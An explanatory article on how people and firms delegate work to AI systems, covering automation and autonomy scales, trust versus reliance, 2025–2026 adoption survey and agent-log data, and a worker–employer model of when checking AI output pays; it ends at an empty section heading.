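# Delegating Work to AI Systems over Time: How Reliance Develops and What Governs Its Pace

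## What it means to delegate a task to an AI system

Delegating a task to an AI system means having the system do all or part of it while a person or firm stays responsible for the result. Most systems used this way run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and produce text, code or commands in reply to a request. Both an accountant who has a chatbot write a letter and an insurer whose software settles small claims overnight are delegating. People usually give AI systems more independence gradually. They first ask for help, then accept output with light edits, and later let a system act while they supervise it or do other work. Engineers and psychologists studied the same progression in cockpits, control rooms and undersea vehicles long before language models existed, and much of the vocabulary for describing it comes from their work.

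### Execution, verification and responsibility

A task involves executing the work (reading the invoice, writing the paragraph, booking the flight), verifying it, and answering for the result. Verifying means spending effort to check the work for errors, before or after it takes effect. When one person does all three, there is little reason to distinguish them.

A machine can take over one component of a task without the others. A translator who has software write the first draft and then checks it line by line against the original has delegated execution and kept verification. A novelist who writes every sentence and then runs a spelling checker has done the reverse. Responsibility is harder to delegate because it has two layers. A machine can look after a result from hour to hour, for example by noticing that a delivery is late and deciding to reorder, but people generally still answer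 for that result to a client or a regulator. The SRA, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, applied that rule when it authorised Garfield, a law firm whose AI system prepares claims. Named solicitors answer for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, argues that delegation is more than dividing a task into pieces, because whoever delegates also assigns authority and responsibility. Authority is the right to decide and to stop the work. A person or system can be assigned to check work without being given either authority or responsibility. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) points out that a critic may find a fault in a workflow and have no authority to halt it. A firm gains little from having one model check another's work if the work proceeds whatever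 the checker reports.

Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, use the word more narrowly. They reserve "cognitive delegation" for the harmful case, in which people outsource their reasoning and perform worse when the tool is gone. The neutral sense is more useful because it lets researchers ask whether delegation causes loss of skill, rather than making that loss part of the definition.

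### Agents and autonomy

A chatbot returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Autonomy is how much a system decides and does between human interventions.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a choice that developers make, separate from an agent's ability. With the same model and tools, a developer can have an agent check with the user before every step or only when it gets stuck. Autonomy is also distinct from how much an agent can affect the world. A program that runs unattended all day but can only call a calculator has high autonomy and very little reach, while an agent that has a browser, a file system and an email account but asks for feedback at each turn has low autonomy and much greater reach.

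*Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes two senses of autonomy, self-sufficiency (working without help) and self-directedness (freedom from outside control). A robot vacuum cleaner that cleans a room without assistance is self-sufficient. The Mars rover had little self-direction because NASA engineers controlled it tightly. An AI system may be able to review a whole contract without help but do so only when someone tells it to.

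### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will do a task well enough, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output or letting it act, whatever one believes about it. The distinction comes from Lee and See's 2004 review of automation research, *Trust in automation*. In their account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and that intention leads to reliance only if circumstances allow.

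Circumstances often prevent people's reliance on a tool from matching their trust in it. A clerk in a benefits office may think the eligibility tool is frequently wrong but still rely on it, because office rules require her to enter its score and she has four minutes for each file. A manager in the same office may consider the scheduling assistant excellent but never use it, because making the rota herself takes five minutes and setting up the assistant would take thirty. Lee and See likewise note that an operator may have no time to engage the automation, or that the effort of engaging it may outweigh the benefit.

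Some of the literature instead follows Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) in defining trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which is closer to an intention than to an attitude. *Trust Us* reconciles the two definitions by adding risk, and proposes that people weigh their attitude towards a system against the risk they perceive, which results in their willingness to depend on it. Because the definitions differ, two surveys of "trust in AI" may have measured different things.

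People can trust an AI system and still keep control of the task, as an experiment at the Politecnico di Milano shows. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) reports how 56 people, most of them computing students, watched short videos and inspected answers about them that the researchers presented as an AI system's. After each answer, participants rated their trust from 0 to 4 and chose what they would do with a similar task in future: reject the AI's help, use it and check independently, or delegate fully. Across 392 trials, they chose checking in 59%, rejection in 29% and full delegation in 12%. When a person's trust rating was one point above their own average, the odds of a choice further towards full delegation were about fifteen times higher. Yet in 172 of the 217 trials with high trust (3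 or 4), participants still chose to check or reject. They chose full delegation in only 3 of the 175 trials with low trust. The experiment probably understates how common full delegation with low trust is at work, since participants only stated an intention, had no deadline and had no employer telling them to use the tool.

### Levels of automation

The best-known scale for dividing work between people and computers comes from a study of underwater robots, Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). Engineers at the time could not build a machine that would work alone on the seabed, so Sheridan and Verplank looked for arrangements in which a human supervised and a computer made some of the decisions. Later writers condensed their three-page table into ten lines, which run roughly as follows.

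| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the human decides and does everything |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the human approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the human vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports to the human |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only when the human asks |
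| 9 | Acts, and reports only when it selects something to report |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the human |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for people who are too busy to respond to every request, because an action they ignore is blocked at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) made the scale more precise by applying it separately to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. A single product can then be highly automated in one function and barely automated in another. For example, software might collect every contract a company has signed, highlight unusual clauses and file the signed copy by itself, but leave the decision to a lawyer. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) included levels of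 automation in *Automation* (2003), a chapter of its design standard. They are still in use. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) aligns its own five levels with the 1978 scale.

Critics object to how people use the scale more than to the original table. As Johnson and colleagues point out, Sheridan and Verplank wrote it for "a single elemental decisive step". Later users applied it to whole jobs. Reviewing a contract involves dozens of such steps, so one number for the entire review hides most of what matters. The ranking is also doubtful. A computer that only narrows a list of options sits near the bottom, but if the human can't otherwise find out what the options were, the computer has made much of the decision. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning question whether such scales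 predict human performance well enough to guide design at all. Shneiderman (2020) rejects the assumption that more automation must mean less human control. He puts the two on separate axes and wants designers to aim for high levels of both.

### The Human Agency Scale

Recent scales for AI agents are based on the human's role in the work. Feng and colleagues name five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. The approver hears from the agent only when the agent meets an obstacle or needs sign-off. The observer can only read the logs and press an emergency stop. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses these roles to classify the risk of agents that companies build in-house.

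The Human Agency Scale describes tasks instead of products. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, introduced it to record how much human involvement a task needs:

- H1: the agent handles the task alone.
- H2: the agent needs a little human input to do its best work.
- H3: human and agent work as equal partners and do better than either alone.
- H4: the agent cannot finish the task without human input.
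- H5: the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement.

A higher number on this scale means more human work, the reverse of the 1978 scale. Shao and colleagues asked 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations how much collaboration their own tasks would need, and had AI experts rate what was feasible on the same scale. Workers' answers reflect preferences as well as necessity. The experts' ratings come from early 2025, and a task that needed a human partner then may now need only a quick check. The experts also agreed only moderately on feasible levels, scoring 0.51 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The definition of H3 combines equal shares of work with better results, but a pair can share the work equally without getting better results. The scale's main weakness is that it doesn't account for checking, so a worker who writes half the text and one who writes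 none but reads every line may both answer "moderate collaboration".

### A contract lawyer in five stages

Consider an invented lawyer at a manufacturing company who reviews about forty supplier contracts a month.

A person can delegate part of a task by asking a question. For example, she might ask a chatbot what a "most favoured customer" clause usually obliges a seller to do, then read the contract herself. She has delegated some of the search for information but still makes every judgement about the contract.

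**Drafting.** She has the system write a replacement clause, then reworks it, still checking each word. The first wording now comes from the system. This matters because she edits what is on the page and may not think of the clause she would have written herself.

**First review.** She uploads whole contracts, and the system lists where they depart from company policy and proposes changes. The system now carries out almost all of the review, but she still verifies it by comparing the list with the full text, which takes up most of her time on the file.

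**Approval.** An agent now fetches contracts from the inbox, marks them up and prepares the email to the supplier, but it sends nothing until the user approves. The agent decides the order of the steps and carries them out. The user now checks the agent's summary of the contract instead of reading the contract itself.

**Exceptions.** The agent settles standard contracts alone and sends her only those outside limits she has set, such as a liability cap above a certain sum. The agent now decides which contracts she sees. This is close to level 9 on the 1978 scale, although she wrote the limits. If the agent misreads an unusual clause as a standard one, the contract never reaches her. To catch such cases, she has to review a sample of the contracts it settled alone.

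Her responsibility does not change over time. Garfield is a real example of the later stages, except that the client must approve each step, a safeguard the invented lawyer has dropped. According to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, the founder read every document the system generated at launch and planned to move to risk-based sampling once he was confident in them.

### Hard cases

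A radiologist who reads a scan and records her finding before switching on the AI's marks has delegated a second check, not the reading itself. She relies on that check if a mark leads her to change her finding. If she sees the marks first, they steer where she looks, which can lead to automation bias, the habit of letting a system's output replace one's own search for evidence. The case is harder if she still records her finding first but reads faster each month because she expects the marks to catch whatever she misses. She has then shifted part of the reading to the AI, though no record of the procedure would show it.

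Suppose a programmer approves every command that a coding agent proposes without reading any of them. He is formally an approver at level 5, but because he would approve any command, his clicks are hardly interventions, and the agent is running on its own by the definition of autonomy above. He has delegated execution and stopped verifying it, but he is still responsible for the result. Feng and colleagues call this kind of approval rubber stamping and list preventing it as an open design problem. They also suggest that an agent that needs only a simple approval to do something risky may be about as dangerous as one that needs none.

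An insurer routes incoming claims to a model. The purchasing department bought the software, an IT team connected it, and an operations manager set the threshold for payment. No one person decided to let a machine settle claims. This is still delegation, because the firm handed over the execution of the task and remains responsible for the result. It is harder to say who trusts the model, since trust is an attitude and the people whose attitudes count may never have seen the model's output. Verification can lapse without anyone deciding to drop it, because each department may assume that another one checks. A claims handler may also have to defend a decision to a customer without the authority to reverse it.

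### Breadth, depth and oversight

Three quantities describe how far delegation has gone. Breadth is the share of a person's or firm's tasks in which a system does some of the work. Depth is the share of a given task that the system carries out. Oversight is the share of its output that people check.

Suppose the lawyer's job has 25 recurring tasks and she uses AI in 10 of them. Breadth is 10/25, or 40%. If a contract review has 20 steps and the agent performs 16, depth is 80%. If the agent refers 6 of the month's 40 contracts to her and she samples 4 of the other 34, oversight is 10/40, or 25%. When she checked every first review, oversight was 100%, and breadth may well have been the same as now. A survey covering only whether she uses AI, or for how many tasks, would have missed the drop in oversight.

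Both measures are crude. Counting steps gives the same weight to formatting a page and to accepting an indemnity. Counting checked documents treats a ten-second glance like a full rereading, so it would be better to measure the minutes spent checking or the share of planted errors caught, where somebody can collect that data. Chiatti and colleagues propose recording recovery as well as scope and oversight. Recovery covers whether the person notices a problem, interrupts the system and takes back control. They have not yet tried the scheme on real work, but the addition is sensible, because broad delegation with quick recovery can be safer than narrow delegation that nobody inspects. How much checking is enough also depends on whether an action can be undone, which Tomašev and colleagues call reversibility. The lawyer can correct a draft next week if her sample turns up a mistake, but by then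 an email accepting a supplier's terms has already been sent.

The three quantities also differ in how easily outsiders can observe them. A company that sells an AI tool can use its logs to count how often people bring it each kind of task, and to estimate how much of each task the tool completes. But the logs don't record checking done outside the tool, such as when a lawyer prints the result and marks it up by hand.

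## How much work has been handed over, and how fast

About half of US employees use AI at work at least occasionally, and roughly a third use it several times a week. Most of them have it help with part of a task and do the rest themselves. In 2026, a much smaller group, mostly users of coding agents, began handing over jobs that would take a person a full day. Nearly all the detailed data are American. Surveys are the best source on how many people use AI, while much of the evidence on how much work they hand over comes from the logs of companies that sell AI tools.

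### How many workers use AI

The polling company Gallup asks a random sample of US employees each quarter how often they use AI in their role. The latest figures, for August 2026, come from Gallup's tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence*. Earlier figures come from Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*, which covers 23,068 people, and from later quarterly write-ups by Gallup, including Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* and *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*.

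| Quarter | A few times a year or more | A few times a week or more | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 40% | 19% | 8% |
| Q3 2025 | 45% | 23% | 10% |
| Q4 2025 | 46% | 26% | 12% |
| Q1 2026 | 50% | 28% | 13% |
| Q2 2026 | 52% | 30% | 15% |
| Q3 2026 | 53% | 32% | 16% |

In the year to August 2026, the share of employees who use AI at all grew by less than a fifth, while the share who use it daily grew by more than half. Growth in overall use has also slowed, to one percentage point in the latest quarter. Daily use is 44% in technology, 29% in finance and 24% in professional services, and between 8% and 17% in the other seven industries.

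Other surveys give different levels, mostly because their questions differ. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses the Real-Time Population Survey, which reaches about 5,000 US adults under 65 each quarter. In May 2026, 45% of the workers among them said they used generative AI for their job. Gallup's 53% is higher partly because it includes people who use AI only a few times a year. The Real-Time Population Survey's figure is 39% when the question covers only the past week, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. All these figures may be too low, since people may not notice AI built into their other software.

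One survey found that adoption had stopped growing. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, questioned 25,146 US workers in six quarterly waves from December 2024 to March 2026. Adoption was near 30% in early 2025, then settled in the mid-to-high 30s for the rest of the year, with a dip at the end. They also cite falling Google searches for "ChatGPT" and "Gemini", but this is weak evidence because people who already have the app don't need to search for it.

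The plateau was probably a pause. Gallup's total also barely moved in the last quarter of 2025, but it rose again in 2026. The Real-Time Population Survey showed no pause. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), reports that adoption in that survey was about 41% in November 2025, after its fastest quarterly growth. Hartley and colleagues copied their main question from the same survey, so wording can't explain the disagreement, but they recruited people through a different company and included workers over 65. Their comparable surveys abroad in 2025 found adoption below 25% in Italy, Canada and Japan but about 40% or more in Ireland, the UK and Australia.

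### How many tasks AI takes part in

A person who uses AI for one task out of ten counts as a user in all of these surveys. To measure breadth within jobs, Bick and colleagues showed each worker the ten most important tasks for their occupation, taken from a US government database, and asked which they performed and which they used generative AI for. They call the result "widespread but shallow". More than 20% of workers use AI in four out of five occupations, but more than 70% do in only about one in six. The highest rate of AI use for any single task is 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information, and the rate is zero for driving trucks and for preparing rooms to treat patients.

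Most computer programmers use AI for something, but they differ in which tasks they hand over, as do workers in the other occupations with the most users. Adoption has risen quickly in some occupations. Among managers, it reached 72% in the second quarter of 2026, up from 50% a year earlier, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026). Managers are a small part of the sample, so the true increase could be noticeably smaller or larger.

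In July 2026, the research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos asked 1,106 employed US adults about a shorter list of office tasks. Ipsos had recruited them by random selection of postal addresses. Of the 1,103 who gave valid answers, Epoch AI counted 469 who had used AI at least partly for work in the past week. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports AI use for all ten tasks. Among people who do each task, 25% used AI to maintain records, 39% to read work documents, 46% to analyse data and 57% to design computer systems or software.

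The title refers to the 20% of respondents who said AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. Data analysis was the most common such task, at 7.1% of respondents. The question left out work that people used to do themselves, so it covers only some of the work now given to AI. The result also doesn't show that anyone lost a job, because the coworker may now do something else.

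In March, Epoch AI had asked a broader question of employed people who used AI at least as much for work as for personal purposes. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) reports that 27% said AI had replaced some of their existing tasks and 21% said they had started new tasks because of it. The March and July results don't form a trend because they come from different groups answering different questions. A monthly series began in October with a survey of 2,015 adults, but Epoch AI warns in *Polling on AI usage* (2026) that further changes in wording may affect comparisons with the earlier polls.

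### How much of each task AI does

Few workers have handed over a whole task. Epoch AI found that AI does most or all of the work for 10% of those who design computer systems or software, and for under 7% in each of the other nine tasks. The figure of under 7% is hard to reconcile with the 7.1% of all respondents who said AI had taken over data analysis from a colleague or contractor. The mismatch could arise because managers who once sent analysis to a contractor may never have counted it among their own tasks.

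Workers saved time on 37% of the tasks where AI did part of the work and on 53% of those where it did most or all of it. People may hand over more of the tasks that AI does well, so this doesn't prove that handing over more saves more time. About one AI-assisted task in six now takes longer than before, whether AI does a little of the work or nearly all of it.

Respondents also said they used 66% of outputs unchanged or with only minor edits, though only 6% had no changes at all, and that 5% needed major reworking or had to be mostly redone. These figures are a poor guide to whether anyone checked the outputs, because a lawyer might leave a draft unedited after reading it closely and finding nothing wrong, or without reading it at all.

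Estimates of working time also suggest shallow use. According to the FRED Blog, the share of all US work hours in which people used generative AI grew from 4.1% to 6.3% between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. By workers' own estimates, the share of hours saved grew from 1.6% to 2.2%. Over the same period, the share of workers who had used AI in the past week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%. If users work average hours, new users account for roughly three quarters of the increase in hours of use, because the share of a user's work time assisted by AI rose only from about 14.5% (4.1/28.2) to 16% (6.3/39.2). The blog concludes that existing users are relying on AI more heavily, but Bick and colleagues, who helped run the survey, found that weekly hours per work user had stayed flat since late 2024.

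Employees report that AI has changed their jobs modestly. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, while most notice no change in collaboration or mental effort. According to Gallup, only 14% of employees in organisations that had introduced AI strongly agreed in May 2026 that it had transformed how work gets done there.

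### Day-long tasks given to Codex

Codex is an agent that OpenAI sells for programming and, increasingly, other office work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared its logs with those of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. All six authors list OpenAI as an affiliation, two of them as paid contractors, and the company has an interest in the results. The study divided people who had used either product in the previous 28 days into three groups.

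| Population, June 2026 | Share who used Codex | Codex's share of generated text |
|---|---|---|
| People with personal accounts | under 1% | 16.5% |
| People with accounts through an organisation | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | nearly all | 99.8% |

The last column counts output tokens, the small units of text a model produces. This count overstates how much work has moved to Codex, because an agent produces a lot of text while inspecting files and running commands before it reaches a result.

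In the study, 2.1% of Codex users with personal accounts sent at least one request in December 2025 that would have taken an experienced person more than eight hours. By May 2026, 25.6% did. The share who sent at least one request of more than one hour rose from 35.4% to 70.2% over the same period.

A small OpenAI model, gpt-5-mini, read the requests and estimated how long each of these tasks would take a person; nobody timed people doing them. When Johnston and colleagues tried the same method on 1,000 programming-contest problems, its estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest human solvers. That is a reasonable result for short, self-contained puzzles, but it is little evidence of whether the model can tell a six-hour office task from a ten-hour one. OpenAI's own summary, *How agents are transforming work* (2026), calls the thresholds "directional rather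 than exact".

The sample also covered only 0.1% of personal accounts whose owners had agreed to let OpenAI train models on their data. The number of Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, so many of the people in the May figure were probably not in the December one. The rise therefore doesn't show that the same people gradually handed over longer tasks.

The share of users with "at least one" long request can also rise simply because people send more requests. If 1% of requests were day-long, a person who sent 2 requests in a month would have a 2% chance of sending at least one day-long request (1 − 0.99²), and a person who sent 29 would have a 25% chance (1 − 0.99²⁹). Heavier use alone could produce the whole increase only if each user sent about fourteen times as many requests, so people probably did begin to ask for longer tasks, but by less than the headline figures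 imply.

The estimates also cover only how long a person would have needed to do the requested work. They don't account for whether the agent succeeded or how long the user spent checking and correcting its work. They therefore don't establish the claim in Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* that the one-hour requests saved more than an hour of human work.

Even with these reservations, other measures in the study point the same way. The share of weekly Codex users who invoked a "skill", a saved set of instructions for a recurring job, rose from 5.4% in March to 26.6% in June. Running several agents at once is still mostly confined to OpenAI, where almost 29% of staff who used Codex had at least five working simultaneously at some point in a single week. About two thirds of Codex users elsewhere never ran two at the same time.

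### Slow growth in users, fast growth in work

The amount of work people hand over to AI can multiply even when a survey finds almost no new users. In an invented group of 1,000 workers, 400 use AI in both January and June. In January, each of the 400 gives it tasks that would have taken them one hour a week, or 400 hours in total. By June, 380 of them still do the same, but the other 20 have started running agents that do 40 hours' worth of work a week for each of them. The weekly total is now 380 + 800 = 1,180 hours.

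Adoption is 40% at both dates, and the typical user still hands over one hour of work. But the total work done by AI has nearly tripled, and 5% of users account for two thirds of it. A company that studied only the customers who use its agents would see a dramatic increase in delegated work, but only among those 20 people, who make up 2% of the workforce.

Johnston and colleagues found the same kind of concentration in organisations. Codex produced 88.3% of all the text that engineers with organisational accounts generated using OpenAI's products, but the average engineer got only 26.8% of their text from it. For legal staff, the figures were 17.6% and 1.9%. The first figure in each pair gives heavy users more weight, while the second counts everyone equally.

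The 25.6% also shrinks when the base is everyone who uses OpenAI's products through a personal account. Fewer than 1% of them use Codex, so if the sampled Codex users are typical, fewer than 0.3% of personal-account users gave it a day-long task in May. A national survey of a few thousand people would be too small to show that group clearly.

Surveys that measure hours of AI use can miss growth in delegation, even among heavy users, because people can hand over more work without spending more time. Someone who spends ten minutes instructing an agent that then works all afternoon may report ten minutes of AI use. A colleague who spends three hours discussing a draft with a chatbot will report far more, though the chatbot may have done less of the work.

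Company logs have limitations too. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with task counts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft chat logs, and no two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4. The software that sorts the chats usually has no information about the user's occupation, so it puts many chats into generic categories. It labelled more than 15% of OpenAI's chats as editing written materials, a task that belongs to the occupations of only 2.4% of workers. Most people who edit do so as part of a larger task, such as preparing a report.

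### What models can do and what people have them do

The abilities of AI systems have grown much faster than their use. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and human evaluators judge whether the result is at least as good as a paid professional's. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Anthropic's model Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. The success rate thus rose sixteenfold in about thirteen months, while the share of US employees who use AI daily at work rose from 10% to 16% in a year.

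The two rates measure different things, and a large jump in ability need not produce a large jump in use. Bick and colleagues set out a simple model of the decision. A worker *i* uses AI for task *t* when the productivity gain *g* is at least as large as that worker's own cost of adopting it, which they write as χ:

*g*ₜ ≥ χᵢₜ

Some barriers to adopting AI affect everyone doing a task, such as confidential data, while others are personal, such as a lack of practice with AI. Suppose ten accountants could each save 3 hours a month by using AI for the same task, but the barriers are equivalent to losing 1 hour a month for four of them and 6 hours for the other six. Only the first four would adopt it. A better model that saves 5 hours would not change that, but one that saves 7 hours would lead all ten to adopt it. The pace of adoption thus depends on how many people are close to the point where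 the time saved outweighs the barriers, and lowering the barriers can have the same effect as improving the model.

Researchers have tried to predict how much workers use AI from what it can do, by scoring occupations and tasks for their "exposure" to AI. Bick and colleagues found that such scores account for 5% to 53% of the differences in adoption across occupations and 7% to 44% across tasks, depending on the score. Clerical workers use AI less than their scores predict, perhaps because of privacy rules or limited technical skills, and people with considerable independence at work often use it more. The scores are predictions, some made years ago for much weaker systems, so better measures of AI's abilities might explain more. But a task's score can't explain why only some of the workers who do that task use AI for it. Such differences are common, since no task has an adoption rate above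 70%.

The Codex figures also suggest that use depends on more than a model's ability. Johnston and colleagues argue that otherwise adoption would be much the same wherever the same model is available. In the past month, 17.3% of users in other organisations had tried Codex, compared with almost everyone at OpenAI. In OpenAI's legal and recruiting departments, Codex's share of generated text was close to zero in January 2026 and about 20% in early April, then reached roughly 75% within a month. The tools improved over that period, but the company was also training its staff to use them, and its employees pay nothing for usage and know the technology unusually well. OpenAI's figures therefore show how fast work can be handed over when most obstacles are gone, and are a poor guide to how fast an ordinary insurer or law firm would do it.

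None of these studies isolates how much of the pace comes from better models. Better models are probably the main reason people can now delegate a day's work, but they don't explain most of the variation between workers and between firms. Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for the gap between the autonomy models can handle and the autonomy people give them.

That gap may be smaller than the Remote Labor Index suggests. Epoch AI has tested models on its staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. The top models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including those two newer ones,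 met the standard. Epoch is one small research group, and its work is harder to specify than much office work. Still, an analyst there who has AI draft part of a report and finishes it herself may already be using the model about as fully as the quality of its work allows.

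## When handing over a task pays: the cost of checking

A person with access to an AI system can do a task alone, have the system do it and check the result, or accept the system's result unchecked. Checking takes effort, which offsets part of what delegation saves. Skipping the check saves more effort but lets the system's mistakes through. The best choice depends on how often the person and the system succeed, how much harm a failure does, and how easily the person can find errors. Workers and employers often rank the three options differently because the effort and the consequences of failure affect them differently.

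### A model of the choice

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, work out what a rational worker would do with a single task. The worker succeeds with probability *p*ᵥᵥ and the AI with probability *p*ₐ. The worker gains *b* from success, loses *ℓ* from failure, and bears an effort cost *C* when doing the task alone. Running the AI costs the worker nothing. The worker's expected utility is then:

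- working alone: *b* × *p*ᵥᵥ − *ℓ* × (1 − *p*ᵥᵥ) − *C*
- delegating without checking: *b* × *p*ₐ − *ℓ* × (1 − *p*ₐ)

Subtracting one from the other gives a simple rule. Unchecked delegation beats working alone when

*C* > (*b* + *ℓ*) × (*p*ᵥᵥ − *p*ₐ)

The left side is the effort saved. The right side is the accuracy lost, multiplied by the difference between succeeding and failing.

A worker who checks also chooses an effort *s* between 0 and 1 and detects an AI error with probability φ(*s*). After detecting one, the worker redoes the task at the full cost *C* and succeeds as often as when working alone. Huang and colleagues assume that each extra unit of checking finds fewer errors than the last, since people spot obvious mistakes first and have to recalculate or consult sources to find the rest. Their example uses

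φ(*s*) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2α*s*)

where α is the worker's ability to check. At α = 2, an effort of 0.25 catches half of the errors, 0.5 catches two thirds, and 1 catches 80%.

### A worked example

In the paper's illustrative settings, the worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure. The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Take a worker whose own effort cost is 2.5:

- Alone: 8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 2.5 = 2.0
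- Unchecked: 8 × 0.65 − 6 × 0.35 = 3.1

The worker gives up ten percentage points of accuracy, worth 14 × 0.10 = 1.4, to save effort worth 2.5. Accepting the less accurate result is therefore rational, and a worker can do so without being lazy or misplacing trust.

Catching an AI error turns a certain failure into a 75% chance of success, which is worth 14 × 0.75 = 10.5, minus 2.5 for redoing the task, for a net gain of 8. Errors occur 35% of the time, so the worker's utility with checking is 3.1 + 0.35 × 8 × φ(*s*) − *s*, or 3.1 + 2.8φ(*s*) − *s*. At α = 2, more checking raises utility until its marginal benefit, 11.2/(1 + 4*s*)², falls to 1, which happens at *s* ≈ 0.59. The worker then catches about 70% of errors, and utility is 3.1 + 1.96 − 0.59 ≈ 4.5.

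The employer gains 14 from success, loses 12 from failure and bears 30% of the worker's effort cost:

- Alone: 14 × 0.75 − 12 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 2.5 = 6.75
- Unchecked: 14 × 0.65 − 12 × 0.35 = 4.9
- Checked: the chance of success is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.70 × 0.75 ≈ 0.834, and effort including corrections is 0.59 + 0.35 × 0.70 × 2.5 ≈ 1.2. Utility is 14 × 0.834 − 12 × 0.166 − 0.3 × 1.2 ≈ 9.3.

| Workflow | Chance of success | Worker's effort cost | Worker's utility | Employer's utility |
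|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work alone | 75% | 2.5 | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| Delegate, no checking | 65% | 0 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegate and check (α = 2) | 83% | 1.2 | 4.5 | 9.3 |

The worker and the employer both do best when a strong checker delegates. Of the other two rows, the worker prefers unchecked delegation and the employer prefers no AI. An α of 2 is generous, since Huang and colleagues plot abilities only from 0 to 1. At α = 1, the worker gets about 4.0 and the employer about 8.5.

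### Why behaviour jumps

In this model, each additional task of the same kind that a worker delegates brings the same gain or loss, so if delegating one is worthwhile, delegating all of them is too. Among workers who can't check the AI's work, one with an effort cost of 1.39 does everything by hand, while one with an effort cost of 1.41 delegates everything. Although the two workers are nearly identical, the employer's utility drops from about 7.1 with the first to 4.9 with the second.

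Improving a person's checking can also cause a sudden jump in delegation. A worker with an own cost of 1.0 works alone until α reaches about 0.35, then starts delegating everything and checking with an effort of 0.75. The chance of success then drops slightly, from 75% to 74%, and the employer's utility falls from 7.2 to 7.0. A short training course in reviewing AI output could therefore make the output a little worse, by making delegation just attractive enough for the worker to switch.

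The switch is abrupt partly because the model is simple. When Huang and colleagues add a small cost that grows with the square of the share delegated, workers who can't check move gradually from no delegation to full delegation as the cost of doing the task themselves rises from 1.4 to 1.6. Real jobs also mix easy and hard tasks, so a firm's records could show a smooth rise in AI use even if each employee switched abruptly on each kind of task.

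### Why checking ability decides who gains

For the worker with an own cost of 2.5, checking isn't worthwhile until α exceeds about 0.18, because below that even the first bit of effort finds too few errors to justify it. Between 0.18 and roughly 0.37, the worker checks, but too little for the employer to do better than without AI. The worker and the employer both gain only when α is above 0.37.

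Two employees who are equally quick and accurate on their own can therefore differ greatly in value once they use AI. An employer gets 4.9 from a worker with an α of 0.1 and 8.5 from one with an α of 1. A hiring test that measures only unaided work would miss this difference. Better checkers can also catch more errors with less effort. Going from α = 1 to α = 2 lowers the worker's optimal effort from 0.68 to 0.59 and raises the share of errors caught from 58% to 70%.

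Huang and colleagues also fit their model to 38 X-ray cases read by one clinician. They counted a case as a success only if the reading matched expert labels for all 14 possible conditions. The clinician succeeded on 44.7% of cases alone, the AI on 36.8%, and the clinician with the AI's output on 39.5%, which implies that the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. This fits their warning about weak checkers, but the evidence is thin. The clinician took longer on average with the AI, and the fitted model shows a time saving only after Huang and colleagues subtract an estimate of the time spent on the interface. They also removed cases in which the clinician overruled a correct AI answer, because their model doesn't include such false alarms, though in practice these waste effort and add errors.

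### How a better model can reduce checking

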